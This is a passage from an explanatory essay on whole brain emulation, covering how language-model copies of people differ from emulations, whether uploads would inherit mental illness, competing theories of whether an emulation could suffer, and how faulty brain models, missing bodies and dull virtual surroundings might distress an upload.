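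The copies also tended to answer too well. They correctly answered factual questions that the people could not, and they avoided some common errors of reasoning. Copies would have scored higher for this on a performance test, which is a good reason to score them by how closely they match the person, as Linssen and Koene propose. In a classic experiment, the copies did show a well-known human bias, a preference for whichever option is already selected, but they did not show it in a new experiment. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment.

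The difference between the two studies may be partly due to their questions. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people had probably mentioned in their interviews, though Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too closely. Peng and colleagues asked about matters further from what the copies had been told.

Two other studies from 2026 also found that copies can resemble a group of people without matching the individuals in it. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about their work and built a copy of each. The copies' opinions of new AI products had a similar distribution to the workers', but individual copies did not reproduce the opinions of the workers they were based on. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality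 questionnaires as a particular person would. Many stayed close to the average person's answers, which kept their average error low but captured nothing specific to the individual. The clearest exceptions involved GPT-4, and only for some traits.

These results don't rule out a copy built from records passing a personalised Turing test, and later copies will probably do better. The studies mostly used questionnaires rather than long conversations, and the copies had hours of material rather than a lifetime of letters.

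Even a perfect imitation of this kind would not be an emulation. In Park's study, the same artificial network generated the answers for all 1,052 people, and only the text supplied to it changed. No part of the network corresponded to any person's neurons. Such an imitation is a more capable version of the language model trained on a diary, and it too would have to invent whatever the records left out.

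In a stronger version of the test, the dying man would write down some things he had never told anyone and seal them in an envelope before the scan. A copy built from records could only guess at them. If the upload knew them, at least those memories must have come from his brain. That still wouldn't prove the upload was an emulation, because engineers might one day extract memories from a scan and feed them to a language model. To rule that out, the examiners would have to look at how the upload was built as well as what it said. Nobody can extract memories from a scan yet, and Carboncopies describes a $100,000 prize for the first team to read a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain's wiring.

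### Would an upload inherit mental illness?

If an upload's fidelity is measured by how closely it matches the original person, the upload should keep that person's faults. Keeping dyslexia may seem harmless, but the same standard would also require keeping depression, dementia and pain.

Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, a philosopher and a psychiatrist, argue that even a healthy person's emulation would be capable of becoming mentally ill:

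1. The brain does everything that the mind does.
2. Human brains are prone to mental illness.
3. A whole brain emulation that meets criterion 5, 6a, 6b or 6c replicates all the functions of the brain it copies.
4. So such an emulation has the same propensity for mental disorders.

They regard the second premise as self-evident, and cite an estimate that 21 per cent of American adults experienced mental illness in 2020. The conclusion depends mainly on the third premise, which they take from the definition of an emulation. The argument therefore shows only that a mind without the propensity would not count as a complete emulation, not that engineers would be unable to build one.

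The third premise also requires more than the criteria do. Criterion 5 requires most of a person's memories and skills, and 6a may require only that the emulation can do a job. Some causes of mental illness also lie outside the brain. An underactive thyroid can make people depressed, for example, and an upload would have no thyroid unless the engineers modelled one. Still, the conclusion is plausible for any upload faithful enough to satisfy the dying man. If he tends to become depressed after a loss, a good copy of him will probably do the same.

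Krzanowski and Krzanowski set aside the case of someone who is already ill, on the grounds that an exact copy of a disordered brain would inevitably be disordered. They also set aside uploading. They mention that mistakes in building an emulation might cause disorders of their own, but do not pursue the idea. Linssen and Koene cite them when warning that cheap emulations might develop mental disorders unknown in nature, so the warning rests on very little evidence.

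### The case for repair

Repair raises a problem even when everyone agrees that the condition is bad. In *Brain Health and Brain Emulation*, an article for the Carboncopies Foundation, Ulrich points out that a scan records a brain's damage along with everything else. If engineers gave a patient with Alzheimer's an emulation without the disease, it would not be strictly identical to the scanned brain. They would have to design replacements for the affected parts, and each would add cost and risk. Ulrich therefore advises people who hope to be uploaded to look after their brains. He guesses that the average brain is at its best between the ages of 45 and 65, when it has matured but not yet declined, but he gives no evidence.

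Stopping Alzheimer's in an upload might be easy, because the emulation would get worse only if its engineers modelled the process that damages the brain, but undoing the existing damage could be impossible. If the disease has already destroyed the synapses that held a patient's memory of his wedding, the scan can't supply them.

Some people would go further and redesign the chemistry of a healthy brain. They point out that alcohol, medicines and hormones already change people's personalities. When someone starts taking antidepressants, his friends do not usually conclude that they have lost him. Nobody chose their own hormone levels, which may have little to do with the kind of person they would like to be. An upload could adjust them precisely, perhaps to become calmer or less easily discouraged, without becoming more intelligent.

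This is a good argument against insisting that every chemical detail be preserved, but a weaker one for a complete redesign. The changes we accept are usually small, and many wear off. People do worry about large, permanent changes, and some marriages end because one partner no longer recognises the other. The appeal to accident would also justify replacing things people want to keep. Nobody chose their parents or their first language, but few people would want an engineer to replace their memories of them.

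The technology would make such changes tempting. Linssen and Koene note that an operator could replace every neuron of one type with a variant from a library, even while the emulation was running. Some operators might refuse to let an upload stimulate its own reward centre, while others might regard such stimulation as part of a right to control one's own mind.

### One man, three kinds of fidelity

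"Faithful" could mean faithful to the brain as scanned, to the person when healthy, or to the person's wishes. Suppose the dying man is 74. He has been dyslexic since childhood, has had depression on and off since he was 40, and developed Alzheimer's at 70. He also has constant pain from a damaged hip. At 69, he wrote down what he wanted from an upload.

| Condition | Brain as scanned | Healthy person | What he asked for |
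|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexia | Keep it | Unclear, since he has never been without it | Keep it |
| Depression | Keep it | Remove it | Remove it |
| Alzheimer's | Keep the damage | Restore him as he was at 69 | Restore him as he was at 69 |
| Hip pain | Keep it | Remove it | Remove it, but leave him able to feel pain |
| Shyness | Keep it | Keep it | Remove it |

Fidelity to the brain as scanned gives engineers the clearest target, because they have the scan. It also protects the person scanned from engineers who think they know what he should be like. But an upload could match him on every test and still wake up confused, depressed and in pain. This standard can also preserve things that were never really his. If he was on morphine when he died, an exact copy would begin with a drugged brain, and nobody would think that faithfulness required keeping it drugged.

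Even this standard leaves the engineers some choices. The hip pain depends partly on signals from a joint that the upload won't have. If the engineers connect the brain model to a body with a healthy hip, the pain may disappear without changes to the model. But it may persist, as pain sometimes does after a limb is amputated, and removing it would then mean altering the model.

Fidelity to the healthy person works well as a standard for the morphine and the hip. It works for Alzheimer's only if there is a record of what he was like before the disease. If he took Linssen and Koene's battery at 69, the engineers could use those results as the target instead of his results at 74. The battery would measure how well he used to remember things, but it would not record the memories themselves. The engineers might therefore restore his ability to form new memories and still be unable to recover the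 lost ones.

This standard helps much less with his dyslexia. There was never a version of him who read easily, so the engineers would have to invent one. Depression is an intermediate case. He was a different man before 40, but he has since brought up children and made friends, and his illness may have affected how he did both. In principle, the engineers could remove his tendency to become depressed without removing what he learned from the illness, but nobody knows how to separate the two in a brain.

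Fidelity to his wishes could justify treating his depression and leaving his dyslexia alone, even if a doctor would classify both as disorders. It would also allow him to get rid of his shyness, which is not an illness. However, his wishes may change or conflict. At 74 he may say that he is content as he is, and it is hard to know whether this is a considered view or an effect of the disease. A depressed man might ask for less than he would want when well. His wishes can also justify a repair without making the upload a better copy, and if he asked to be fearless, brilliant and always cheerful, engineers who did everything he asked would build a different person.

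Where possible, the engineers should copy first and repair afterwards. They would give the unrepaired upload the full battery of tests, make one change and test him again. Treating his depression should change his mood scores without altering his memories of his children. He could decide for himself about his dyslexia and shyness after waking up, and could try being less shy for a week before making it permanent. If he had severe Alzheimer's, he might be unable to decide anything, so someone else would have to decide for him, or the engineers would have to follow what he wrote at 69.

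The drawback is that the first test requires running the upload with all his faults. If the emulation is conscious, the engineers would have to switch on a man who is confused and in pain to find out whether they had copied him correctly.

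## Could an emulation suffer, and how would anyone know?

Running an emulation of a confused man in pain is a problem only if the emulation feels something. If it feels what he felt, the engineers have created someone who is confused and in pain, and have left him untreated.

### The argument from preserved organisation

The case for thinking that it would feel something is short:

1. Whether a system can suffer depends on its causal organisation, and not on its material.
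2. A faithful emulation has the same causal organisation as its original.
3. So if the original could suffer, the emulation can too.

An emulation preserves the original's organisation almost by definition, but experiments are needed to test whether a particular model does so.

It is harder to show that suffering depends only on organisation. One reason to think it does is that pain has a recognisable function. According to *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), evolution made some of an animal's states aversive, and suffering may follow when the animal can't act on its aversion. An emulated mouse would have states with the same function, which would make it pull its foot off a hot surface, guard the foot afterwards and avoid that spot the next day. But this account starts from states that the animal already experiences, so it can't show that a copy of the mechanism would experience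 anything.

Functionalists also disagree about how much of a mind's organisation matters for suffering. A few think only inputs and outputs matter, in which case a good enough imitation built from someone's letters could suffer too. Most also require the right internal workings, which an emulation has and the imitation lacks.

### Replacing the neurons one at a time

The best-known defence of functionalism applies Chalmers's thought experiment about gradual replacement to consciousness instead of survival. Wang (2026) sets out this argument in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, then rejects it.

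Suppose surgeons replace the dying man's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. His hip hurts when they begin, and he rates the pain at seven out of ten. Because the chips do what the neurons did, he will still say "seven" after the surgeons replace the last neuron. If he no longer feels pain by then, the pain must have either stopped suddenly or faded.

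A sudden stop would mean that swapping a single neuron turned off his pain, and nothing could explain why that neuron made the difference rather than the one before it. Fading would mean that at some stage he had a pain of three and sincerely called it a seven, never noticing the error even though he was alert and rational. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible. He concludes that the pain stays, because the same organisation produces the same experience in any material.

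This is a strong argument, but nobody could test it by experiment, because the patient would give the same answers whichever theory was true. It also assumes that the chips match the neurons perfectly. The chips sit in the patient's skull, each connected to its neighbours as the old neuron was, whereas an upload running on a rack of servers is physically very different. On one leading theory of consciousness, that difference determines whether the upload is conscious.

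### Theories on which the copy feels nothing

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a property of physical systems called Φ (phi). Φ measures how much a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. It is high in a brain, where each neuron affects thousands of others and is affected by them. In an ordinary computer, each transistor depends on only a few others, and the processor works through the model neurons in batches, so Φ is tiny however good the program is. On this theory, the program describes the emulated brain's causal organisation, but the machine running it doesn't have that organisation.

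The same emulation might feel pain on other hardware. A machine with a separate physical component for each neuron, wired together as in the brain, could have a high Φ. A supporter of the theory can therefore accept that the man with chips in his skull still feels pain while denying that the upload on the server does. Many researchers reject the theory, partly because it implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing useful, could be more conscious than a person.

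On biological views such as Searle's, organisation is not enough for feeling. Some of these views include an account of what biology contributes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, links feeling to the way a brain regulates a body that has to keep itself alive. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) give a reason to doubt the narrowest biological views. They argue that if we met aliens whose behaviour was as sophisticated as ours, we should assume they were conscious, because otherwise humans would be implausibly special. Such aliens might have a very different chemistry, so feeling probably doesn't require our kind of cell, though it might still require being alive.

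Wang offers a newer argument, based on the idea of mortal computation. An ordinary program is "immortal" in the sense that if one laptop breaks, the program will run on another. But suppose a machine has learned to compute by exploiting the quirks of its own components. Its settings would be useless in any other machine, and when it broke, the computation would end too. Wang thinks that brains compute in this way and that consciousness depends on it. He points to three features of mortal computation:

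- It constantly uses energy to keep itself going. The brain's energy use drops sharply in deep anaesthesia and coma.
- It is tied to one particular system, just as an experience always belongs to one particular subject.
- It wears out, just as consciousness fades in dementia and ends in death.

These parallels are loose. A data centre also uses energy constantly and wears out. The brain uses less energy under anaesthesia partly because its neurons are less active, which is what a functionalist would expect. Every conscious creature we know of decays, but an animal that never aged would presumably still suffer if it were burned. Every conscious creature we know of also contains carbon, and functionalists have never taken that as proof that carbon is necessary.

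Wang's reply to the replacement argument is better. He accepts that perfect substitutes for neurons are conceivable but denies that the laws of nature allow them. A neuron's behaviour depends on its chemistry, its blood supply and the surrounding cells that keep its environment stable, so a silicon part might match its signals for a while and then diverge from them. He says the brain's own renewal is different because the brain is maintaining itself. These dependencies make emulation harder, but a functionalist can answer that engineers should model the blood supply and the other cells as well. The objection is fatal only if some of their effects are impossible to compute.

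Wang concludes that uploading fails whether or not the upload is conscious. An upload without consciousness would be pointless, and a conscious one would have its own consciousness instead of the original's. This matters a great deal to someone hoping to survive, but it doesn't resolve the concern about suffering, because an upload's pain would be just as bad even if it weren't the original's.

Kleiner's argument in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* is a greater challenge to functionalists because it starts from their own assumption. He argues that if consciousness is a computation, it can't be the kind that a general-purpose digital computer performs, so it must be a mortal one, meaning one that can't be separated from the hardware it runs on. If he is right, someone could agree that organisation is all that matters and still conclude that an emulation on an ordinary computer feels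 nothing.

| View | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Emulation with a physical part for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Can suffer if its original could | Can suffer if its original could |
| Integrated information theory | Has nothing like the original's experience | Could suffer |
| Biological views | Feels nothing | Feels nothing, unless the machine counts as alive |
| Mortal computation | Feels nothing | Could suffer, if the machine is itself mortal in Wang's sense |

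### Assuming the most

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes what he calls the principle of assuming the most, for people who have to act before this question is settled. As BioEdge quotes it, researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Because the principle assumes only that it "could", someone can follow it without believing in functionalism. When Live Science asked him about pinching the tail of an emulated mouse, for *Uploading the Mind*, he said that there was no easy way to prove that software suffers and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

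The rule places few limits on experiments with an emulated worm, since researchers could do almost anything to it that they may already do to a real one. Nobody knows whether an animal with 300 neurons feels anything, and British law, which regulates experiments on living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, doesn't cover worms.

The same law does not cover flies, although the evidence that insects feel pain is better than the evidence that worms do. Under the rule, an emulated fly would warrant as much concern as a real one. The fly demonstrations of 2026 fell short of emulating a fly, so by that standard they warrant less concern than swatting a real fly.

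*The Interests of Digital Minds* describes how Britain regulates experiments on live animals. The project, the researcher and the institution each need a licence, and the harms must be weighed against the benefits for every application. Researchers must also follow the "Three Rs", which are to replace animals where possible, reduce the number used and refine the methods to cause less pain. A laboratory with emulated mice could follow the same rules. It could run each painful experiment only as many times as needed for statistically reliable results, and use a model without pain circuits whenever the research question didn't involve pain. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, suggests that an experiment too painful to do on an animal may also be too painful to do on its emulation.

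A human emulation would start with the protections owed to a patient or a research volunteer. No ethics committee would let researchers hurt a person to see what happened, so researchers couldn't hurt the emulation for that reason either.

Even someone who thinks that animals have no moral claims of their own might want such a rule. Inverse quotes Sandberg describing theories on which our duties to animals are really duties to humanity. The usual worry behind these theories is that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to one another. Tormenting an emulation that squeals like a mouse, day after day, might have the same effect whether or not the emulation feels anything.

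The rule's main weakness is that it applies our existing standards for animals to their emulations. If we are wrong to treat flies as we do, we will also be wrong to treat emulated flies that way, and there could be far more of them.

### When the copy is partial or wrong

The principle is easiest to apply to a perfect copy, but nobody will start with one. It might not apply at all to many of the models that people find disturbing. CyberChild, a simulated infant built by the scientist Rodney Cotterill, had many connected brain regions but only 21 neurons in each. Spaun, a model built at the University of Waterloo, has 2.5 million neurons and can solve problems but has hardly any body. CyberChild is more like a whole animal, despite being far smaller. Neither model copies a particular brain, so there is no original whose mental properties we could assume it has.

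It makes sense to judge a partial emulation by what it leaves out. If a model of a mouse brain has no pain pathways, there is little reason to assume it feels pain. A cubic millimetre of visual cortex would probably not feel anything if surgeons removed it from a mouse and kept it alive, so a model of that tissue probably doesn't feel anything either.

Errors are more worrying than gaps, because they could produce suffering that the original never had. Gizmodo reports a warning that the first conscious machines would experience their own deficits. An emulated mouse that lies still may feel nothing, or it may be in agony but unable to move because its engineers got the motor neurons wrong, much as patients with locked-in syndrome are awake but paralysed. Its failure to behave like a mouse is therefore poor evidence that it lacks a mouse's feelings. Laboratories will probably run many faulty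 versions before they get a good one.

### Birch's alternative

The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes a more general approach in *The edge of sentience* (2024), which covers octopuses, insects, fetuses, people who are unresponsive after brain injuries, and AI. His *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) recommends asking whether such a being is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, rather than whether it is sentient.

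Roughly, something is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough about it to design precautions. It is an investigation priority if the evidence falls short of that but more research might change this. We owe candidates precautions in proportion to the risk. Birch wants the public to help decide what is proportionate, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he argued for citizens' assemblies.

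In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI. He starts with OpenWorm, a project to emulate a worm's nervous system, and imagines it leading to an OpenFly and then an OpenMouse. A mouse is sentient, so he thinks we should take seriously the possibility that a program recreating all the same computations would be sentient too.

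Sandberg and Birch would probably treat a good mouse emulation in much the same way, but they differ more over bad ones. Sandberg's principle requires an original for comparison, whereas Birch's categories can be applied to anything, so Birch could class a broken mouse model, or even CyberChild, as an investigation priority. Birch also leaves more undecided, since two assemblies could agree that an emulated mouse is a sentience candidate but disagree about whether a cancer drug justifies hurting it.

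He tries to rely on evidence that supporters of many different theories can accept, which is particularly difficult with emulations. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that such approaches have to give up some substance to gain broad appeal. That trade-off is manageable for octopuses, because a functionalist and a follower of Searle can agree that wound-tending is a sign of pain in an animal. But they disagree about whether an emulation's behaviour is evidence of feeling at all, so they can't agree that wound-tending is a sign of pain in an emulated octopus.

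### Behaviour, brain activity and self-report

Researchers would have three kinds of evidence, the simplest of which is behaviour. An emulated mouse might jerk its tail away when pinched, but a reflex can do that. Scientists who study pain in animals therefore look for more flexible behaviour, such as whether an injured animal will accept something unpleasant to get a painkiller, for instance by going to a place it normally avoids. If the emulated mouse did the same, this would be good evidence that the engineers had copied the mouse's whole pain system and not just its reflexes, but it would not show that the system feels like anything when it runs on a computer.

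The cause of a behaviour also affects how strongly it suggests suffering. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we shouldn't give the benefit of the doubt to machines designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. A chatbot that complains of pain has learned from human writing how people complain. An emulated mouse squeals because its engineers copied the circuits that make mice squeal, so it isn't a mimic in this sense. But if the engineers trained the missing parts of the model until it behaved like a mouse, it is closer to being a mimic, and its squeals are weaker evidence that it suffers.

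Researchers could learn more from the emulation's brain activity, because they could record every neuron in the model, which they can't do in a living mouse. In an article carried by MacSurfer, Sandberg says activity resembling an epileptic seizure would suggest the emulation probably wasn't conscious, but that a model that can have a seizure is getting close enough to a real brain to be worrying. Activity like that of a wakeful mouse in pain would be even more worrying.

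But the best hospital measures of consciousness have the same limitation as behaviour. In one, doctors send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure the complexity of the electrical response, which is usually high in people who are awake and low in people under deep anaesthesia. A good emulation of a waking person would also show a complex response. Yet integrated information theory, which inspired the test, implies that the emulation feels nothing if it runs on an ordinary computer. On that theory, doctors would have to test the computer's chips instead of the simulated brain.

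The remaining method is to ask the emulation, but a faithful copy of a person will report pain whether or not it feels any. A man with a sore hip says "it hurts" because certain neurons fire and move his mouth. His emulation reproduces those neurons and everything that drives them, so it will produce the same words, and people would find it hard to hear them and do nothing.

Suppose a researcher thinks functionalism and a biological view are equally likely. If functionalism is true, the chance that the upload will report pain is, say, 99 per cent, allowing 1 per cent for a mistake in the copying. If the biological view is true, the chance is also 99 per cent. By Bayes's rule, the odds after hearing the report are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of these chances:

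1 × (0.99 / 0.99) = 1

The two theories are still equally likely. A thousand uploads all insisting that they were conscious would not change this.

The report does count against some other theories. A person who believes that an immaterial soul controls the brain, or that neurons do something no computer can calculate, should expect the emulation to go wrong, perhaps by being unable to speak or speaking only nonsense. If it talks fluently about its hip, that person is wrong. So Sandberg and Bostrom are partly right that successful emulations would be evidence that minds can run on other materials. Success would rule out theories that predict emulation will fail, but not those that predict an emulation will work perfectly and feel nothing.

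If we give an upload the benefit of the doubt and assume it can feel, its self-reports are the best guide to what hurts and whether treatment is working.

In Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Brian Tomasik argues that whether something suffers has no well-defined answer, unlike how much mass it has. We have to choose which processes to care about, and he tends to care about the algorithm a mind runs rather than its physical features. If he is right, no experiment could tell us whether the emulated mouse suffers, but we could still be inconsistent, for example by caring about one mouse and not the other because of a difference we would call trivial anywhere else.

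### The cost of being wrong

If emulations can suffer and we ignore it, the harm could be enormous. A laboratory that would never get permission to hurt 50,000 mice could run the same painful experiment on an emulated mouse 50,000 times overnight, with no dead animals to draw attention. It would also have a reason not to investigate whether the emulation suffers, because finding that it does would mean waiting for ethical review.

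If emulations can't suffer and we protect them anyway, we lose useful research, and some real animals would be harmed as a result. According to Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter*, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and the Humane Society of the United States oppose most animal research because animals suffer and are too different from people to teach us much about human biology. The objection about suffering wouldn't apply to an emulated mouse that felt nothing. But if regulators made it as hard to experiment on emulated mice as on real ones, some researchers would go back to real mice, which almost everyone agrees can suffer.

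A simple calculation shows how this might work out. Suppose an experiment would hurt 100 live mice, and suppose there is a probability p that an emulated mouse would suffer as much as a live one. Using n emulated mice instead causes less expected suffering as long as

n × p < 100

If p is 10 per cent, the laboratory can expect to do less harm as long as it uses fewer than 1,000 emulated mice. With 50,000, the expected harm would equal that of hurting 5,000 live mice, so the switch would greatly increase expected harm even though the emulations probably feel nothing.

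The principle of assuming the most in effect sets p to 1. This is a sensible precaution if researchers would otherwise leave the emulated mice alone, but if they would otherwise hurt live mice, it wrongly treats the two experiments as equally bad. But the calculation leaves out the animals that researchers would kill to build the emulation, and it assumes that a faulty copy would suffer no more than a healthy mouse. Nobody has a good way to estimate p, either.

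## What in an emulation's body, world or running could make it suffer?

Engineers can start removing the likely causes of an emulation's suffering before they know how likely it is to suffer. We assume from here on that an emulation can feel whatever its original could. The dying man has woken up as an upload, his hip no longer hurts and everyone involved wishes him well, but he could still be miserable because of errors in the model of his brain, a poor body, dull surroundings, running at the wrong speed or a lack of company.

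### Faults in the running brain

A healthy brain balances neurons that excite their neighbours against neurons that inhibit them. If the scan missed more inhibitory synapses than excitatory ones, activity in the emulation could spread unchecked, as it does in an epileptic seizure.

Seizures that involve the whole brain usually make people lose consciousness, but seizures in a single area often don't. One that starts in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, can leave a patient awake and terrified for no reason. So an upload whose activity looked nearly normal might be worse off than one having an obvious whole-brain seizure.

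Chemical errors would be harder to spot. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation probably has to include every neuromodulator, because these chemicals affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. In 2008 researchers knew of more than 200. Many receptors still had no known partner, which suggested that about 50 more signalling chemicals remained to be found, and engineers can't deliberately model undiscovered ones.

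In a 1997 experiment, Smith, Fairburn and Cowen gave 15 women who had recovered from depression a drink that lowered their tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin. Within hours, ten of them had significant symptoms of depression. A similar drink containing tryptophan did not have this effect. People who have never been depressed usually notice little change after the tryptophan-lowering drink. A small error in modelling serotonin might therefore be harmless in most uploads but disastrous for the dying man, who has been depressed on and off since he was 40. Its effects would also last until somebody corrected the error, whereas the women recovered quickly.

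Linssen and Koene, who warned of disorders unknown in nature, also suggest that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it, and that the operator could be liable for the damage. Psychiatrists have learned to treat disorders that occur in biological brains, and their treatments might not work on one caused by a programming decision.

Engineers could reduce the risk by testing parts of the model separately and keeping the first full runs short. Software could also monitor the emulation and pause it whenever its activity became abnormal. The emulated man would feel nothing while paused, and the engineers could fix the fault and restart him from an earlier state. He would not remember the distress, but it would still have happened.

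Monitoring software can recognise a seizure by its rhythm, but nobody knows how to make it recognise despair. Engineers would have to ask the emulation how it felt, and it might be unable to answer. In a talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg warned that some emulations might have lives not worth living and no way to express their wishes.

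### What kind of body does an emulation need?

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system with three main parts. The brain emulator sends motor signals to a body simulator, which moves a virtual body. An environment simulator calculates what that body touches, sees and hears, and the body simulator turns the results into nerve signals for the brain.

They distinguish two standards. An adequate body gives the brain enough information of the right kind to function and act, while a convincing one feels almost or exactly like the original. Similarly, an adequate environment lets researchers test the emulation, and a convincing one is hard to tell from reality. The full system would have to supply a great deal:

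| Sense or system | What the simulation has to supply |
|---|---|
| Sight | Moving images, with the most detail where the eyes are pointing |
| Hearing | Sounds from people and colliding objects, and the way a room changes them |
| Touch | Forces and vibrations on the skin, perhaps updated 1,000 times a second |
| Position and balance | Stretch in the muscles and tendons, and movement of fluid in the inner ear |
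| Temperature and pain | A temperature for each object, and a signal when heat or force is excessive |
| Smell and taste | The spread of odours, and the texture of food in the mouth |
| Blood chemistry | Hormones, nutrients, salt and dissolved gases |

Sandberg and Bostrom think the first emulations need only adequate bodies and surroundings, and that video game technology could already provide the surroundings. For longer runs, they consider a body and communication important, and cite 1966 research in which people deprived of sensation or movement showed intellectual and perceptual problems within days. They suggest that convincing surroundings might be necessary only for an emulation's long-term mental well-being, but that is still reason enough to provide them.

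Saving computing power is a poor reason to give him less convincing surroundings. They estimate that convincing ones would take several hundred teraflops (trillion operations a second). If emulating a human brain takes 5 to 10 exaflops, as the estimate given earlier implies, the surroundings would add only about a hundredth of 1 per cent. Knowing what to simulate is harder. When they wrote, nobody had worked on smell or taste for virtual reality.

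### Breathing, hunger and missing limbs

An upload doesn't need air, but it may still feel as if it does. In 1990 Banzett and colleagues used a drug to paralyse four volunteers completely while a ventilator breathed for them. When the carbon dioxide in their blood rose, they felt a strong need for air, even though they could not move their breathing muscles. An upload without lungs might therefore be comfortable if the body simulator reported a normal level of carbon dioxide. But if the simulator let the level rise, the upload could feel as if it were suffocating without ever passing out.

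Leaving a signal out is also risky, because the brain may take its absence as information. Signals from the stretching of the lungs normally help relieve the feeling of needing air, so leaving them out could make breathlessness worse. Engineers would have to find out how the brain interprets the absence of each signal instead of setting them all to zero.

Sandberg told Gizmodo that life might feel different for an emulation whose glucose and oxygen were always ideal, or which never built up the adenosine that makes people tired. Fear might also feel different without a fluttering stomach, which helps signal to the brain that a person is nervous. He doubts that the body needs nearly as much detail as the brain, and would leave out the spleen.

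An upload that lacks parts of a body might feel something like phantom limb pain. In a survey of 914 American amputees, Ephraim and colleagues (2005) found that about 80 per cent had recently felt pain in the limb they had lost. If the pain arises because the brain no longer receives signals from the limb, an upload with no body might feel pain throughout the body it lacks.

A study by Vaso and colleagues (2014) is evidence against this explanation. They injected a local anaesthetic near the spinal nerves of 31 amputees, and the phantom pain quickly disappeared, then returned when the drug wore off. This suggests the pain comes largely from abnormal signals in the damaged nerves, which a brain-only emulation would not have. Other researchers think changes in the brain also contribute, so the risk to an upload remains uncertain.

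Giving the upload a visible limb might help if he did feel phantom pain. Chan and colleagues (2007) assigned 22 patients who had lost a leg or foot to one of three treatments, and 18 completed the trial. All six who watched a mirror image of their intact foot moving had less pain after four weeks. So did one of the six who faced a covered mirror and two of the six who only imagined the movements. The trial was very small, but the treatment would be easy to provide in a virtual body, which could show the missing limb exactly where the patient felt it.

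*Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) cites experiments in which people stopped feeling present in a virtual body when its movements lagged or when they saw an object in one place and felt it in another.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that engineers could connect every emulated brain to the same generic spinal cord, but the brain might then need months of subjective time to learn to use it, and the body would be essentially paralysed until then. They say this would make an emulation less useful but would not threaten its identity, and they don't discuss how it would feel.

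People can adapt even to severe paralysis. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed 65 people with locked-in syndrome, and 47 said they were happy. Those who had been locked in for longer were more likely to say so. But a newly started upload would have had no time to adapt, and the survey may have missed people who were too unhappy to answer. Scanning the man's own spinal cord as well could avoid the paralysis. The cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so including it would add almost nothing to the cost.

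### Would virtual painkillers be enough?

Sandberg proposes giving emulations virtual painkillers, which he thinks could work much better than real ones. "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain," he says in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. Ordinary drugs spread through the body and have side effects, whereas an engineer could stop only one kind of signal. He told Live Science that researchers could also leave the brain's pain systems out of the simulation.

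Stopping signals from the body would protect an emulated mouse from the pain of a pinched tail, but not from pain that begins in the brain, as some pain does after a stroke. Removing the brain's pain systems would prevent both kinds of pain, if engineers could find all of those systems. However, many of the brain regions involved in pain also help with attention, emotion and decisions, so removing them might change the mouse in other ways.

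Ars Technica points out that Sandberg's proposal assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. An animal can also be frightened, sick, hungry or lonely. Some of the clearest human evidence of suffering without pain comes from patients who wake up during surgery because their general anaesthetic has failed. A national audit in Britain and Ireland published in 2014 found that distress and lasting psychological harm were particularly likely when patients felt paralysed, whether or not they were in pain. An emulation with perfect painkillers but a faulty spinal cord could feel similarly paralysed and distressed for months.

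Painkillers could also hide suffering that they don't relieve. If engineers blocked an emulated mouse's squeals along with its pain signals, they would lose one of the few signs that something else was distressing it. They should therefore block the cause of the pain and leave the mouse able to show distress.

### Dull surroundings

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on comfortable beds in lighted cubicles, wearing translucent goggles and cardboard cuffs over their hands, while an air conditioner hummed (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954). They could get up to eat or use the toilet. The pay was good for the time, but most of them wouldn't stay for more than two or three days. The students became irritable and had trouble concentrating, and many saw things that weren't there.

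The comparison is closest for an upload with a blank virtual world and a body that can barely feel. The students could leave whenever they liked, but an upload may not be able to. They also knew they were in an experiment, and later research suggests that expecting something odd to happen makes people more likely to report it. Reduced sensation isn't always unpleasant, either. Feinstein and colleagues (2018) found that anxiety fell in 50 people with anxiety and related disorders after they floated in warm salt water in a dark, quiet room for an hour. However, those people chose to float for a short time, whereas an upload might live with reduced sensation permanently and without having chosen it.

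A simple virtual world would be less extreme than the cubicle but might also become dull. Sandberg suggested, according to io9, that emulations might be bored in a world like Second Life, an online virtual world with little more than sights and sounds. Sandberg and Bostrom think people might adapt to merely adequate surroundings but would probably find them confining. They also think the surroundings must be plausible but need not be physically exact, because people often don't notice changes of up to 20 per cent in an object's length.

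How varied a virtual world feels depends on the species living in it. A meadow without scents might be bleak for a mouse, even if it looks beautiful. Sandberg told Gizmodo that mice and dogs without a good sense of smell would lead impoverished lives, and that researchers know little about how things smell to a rodent.

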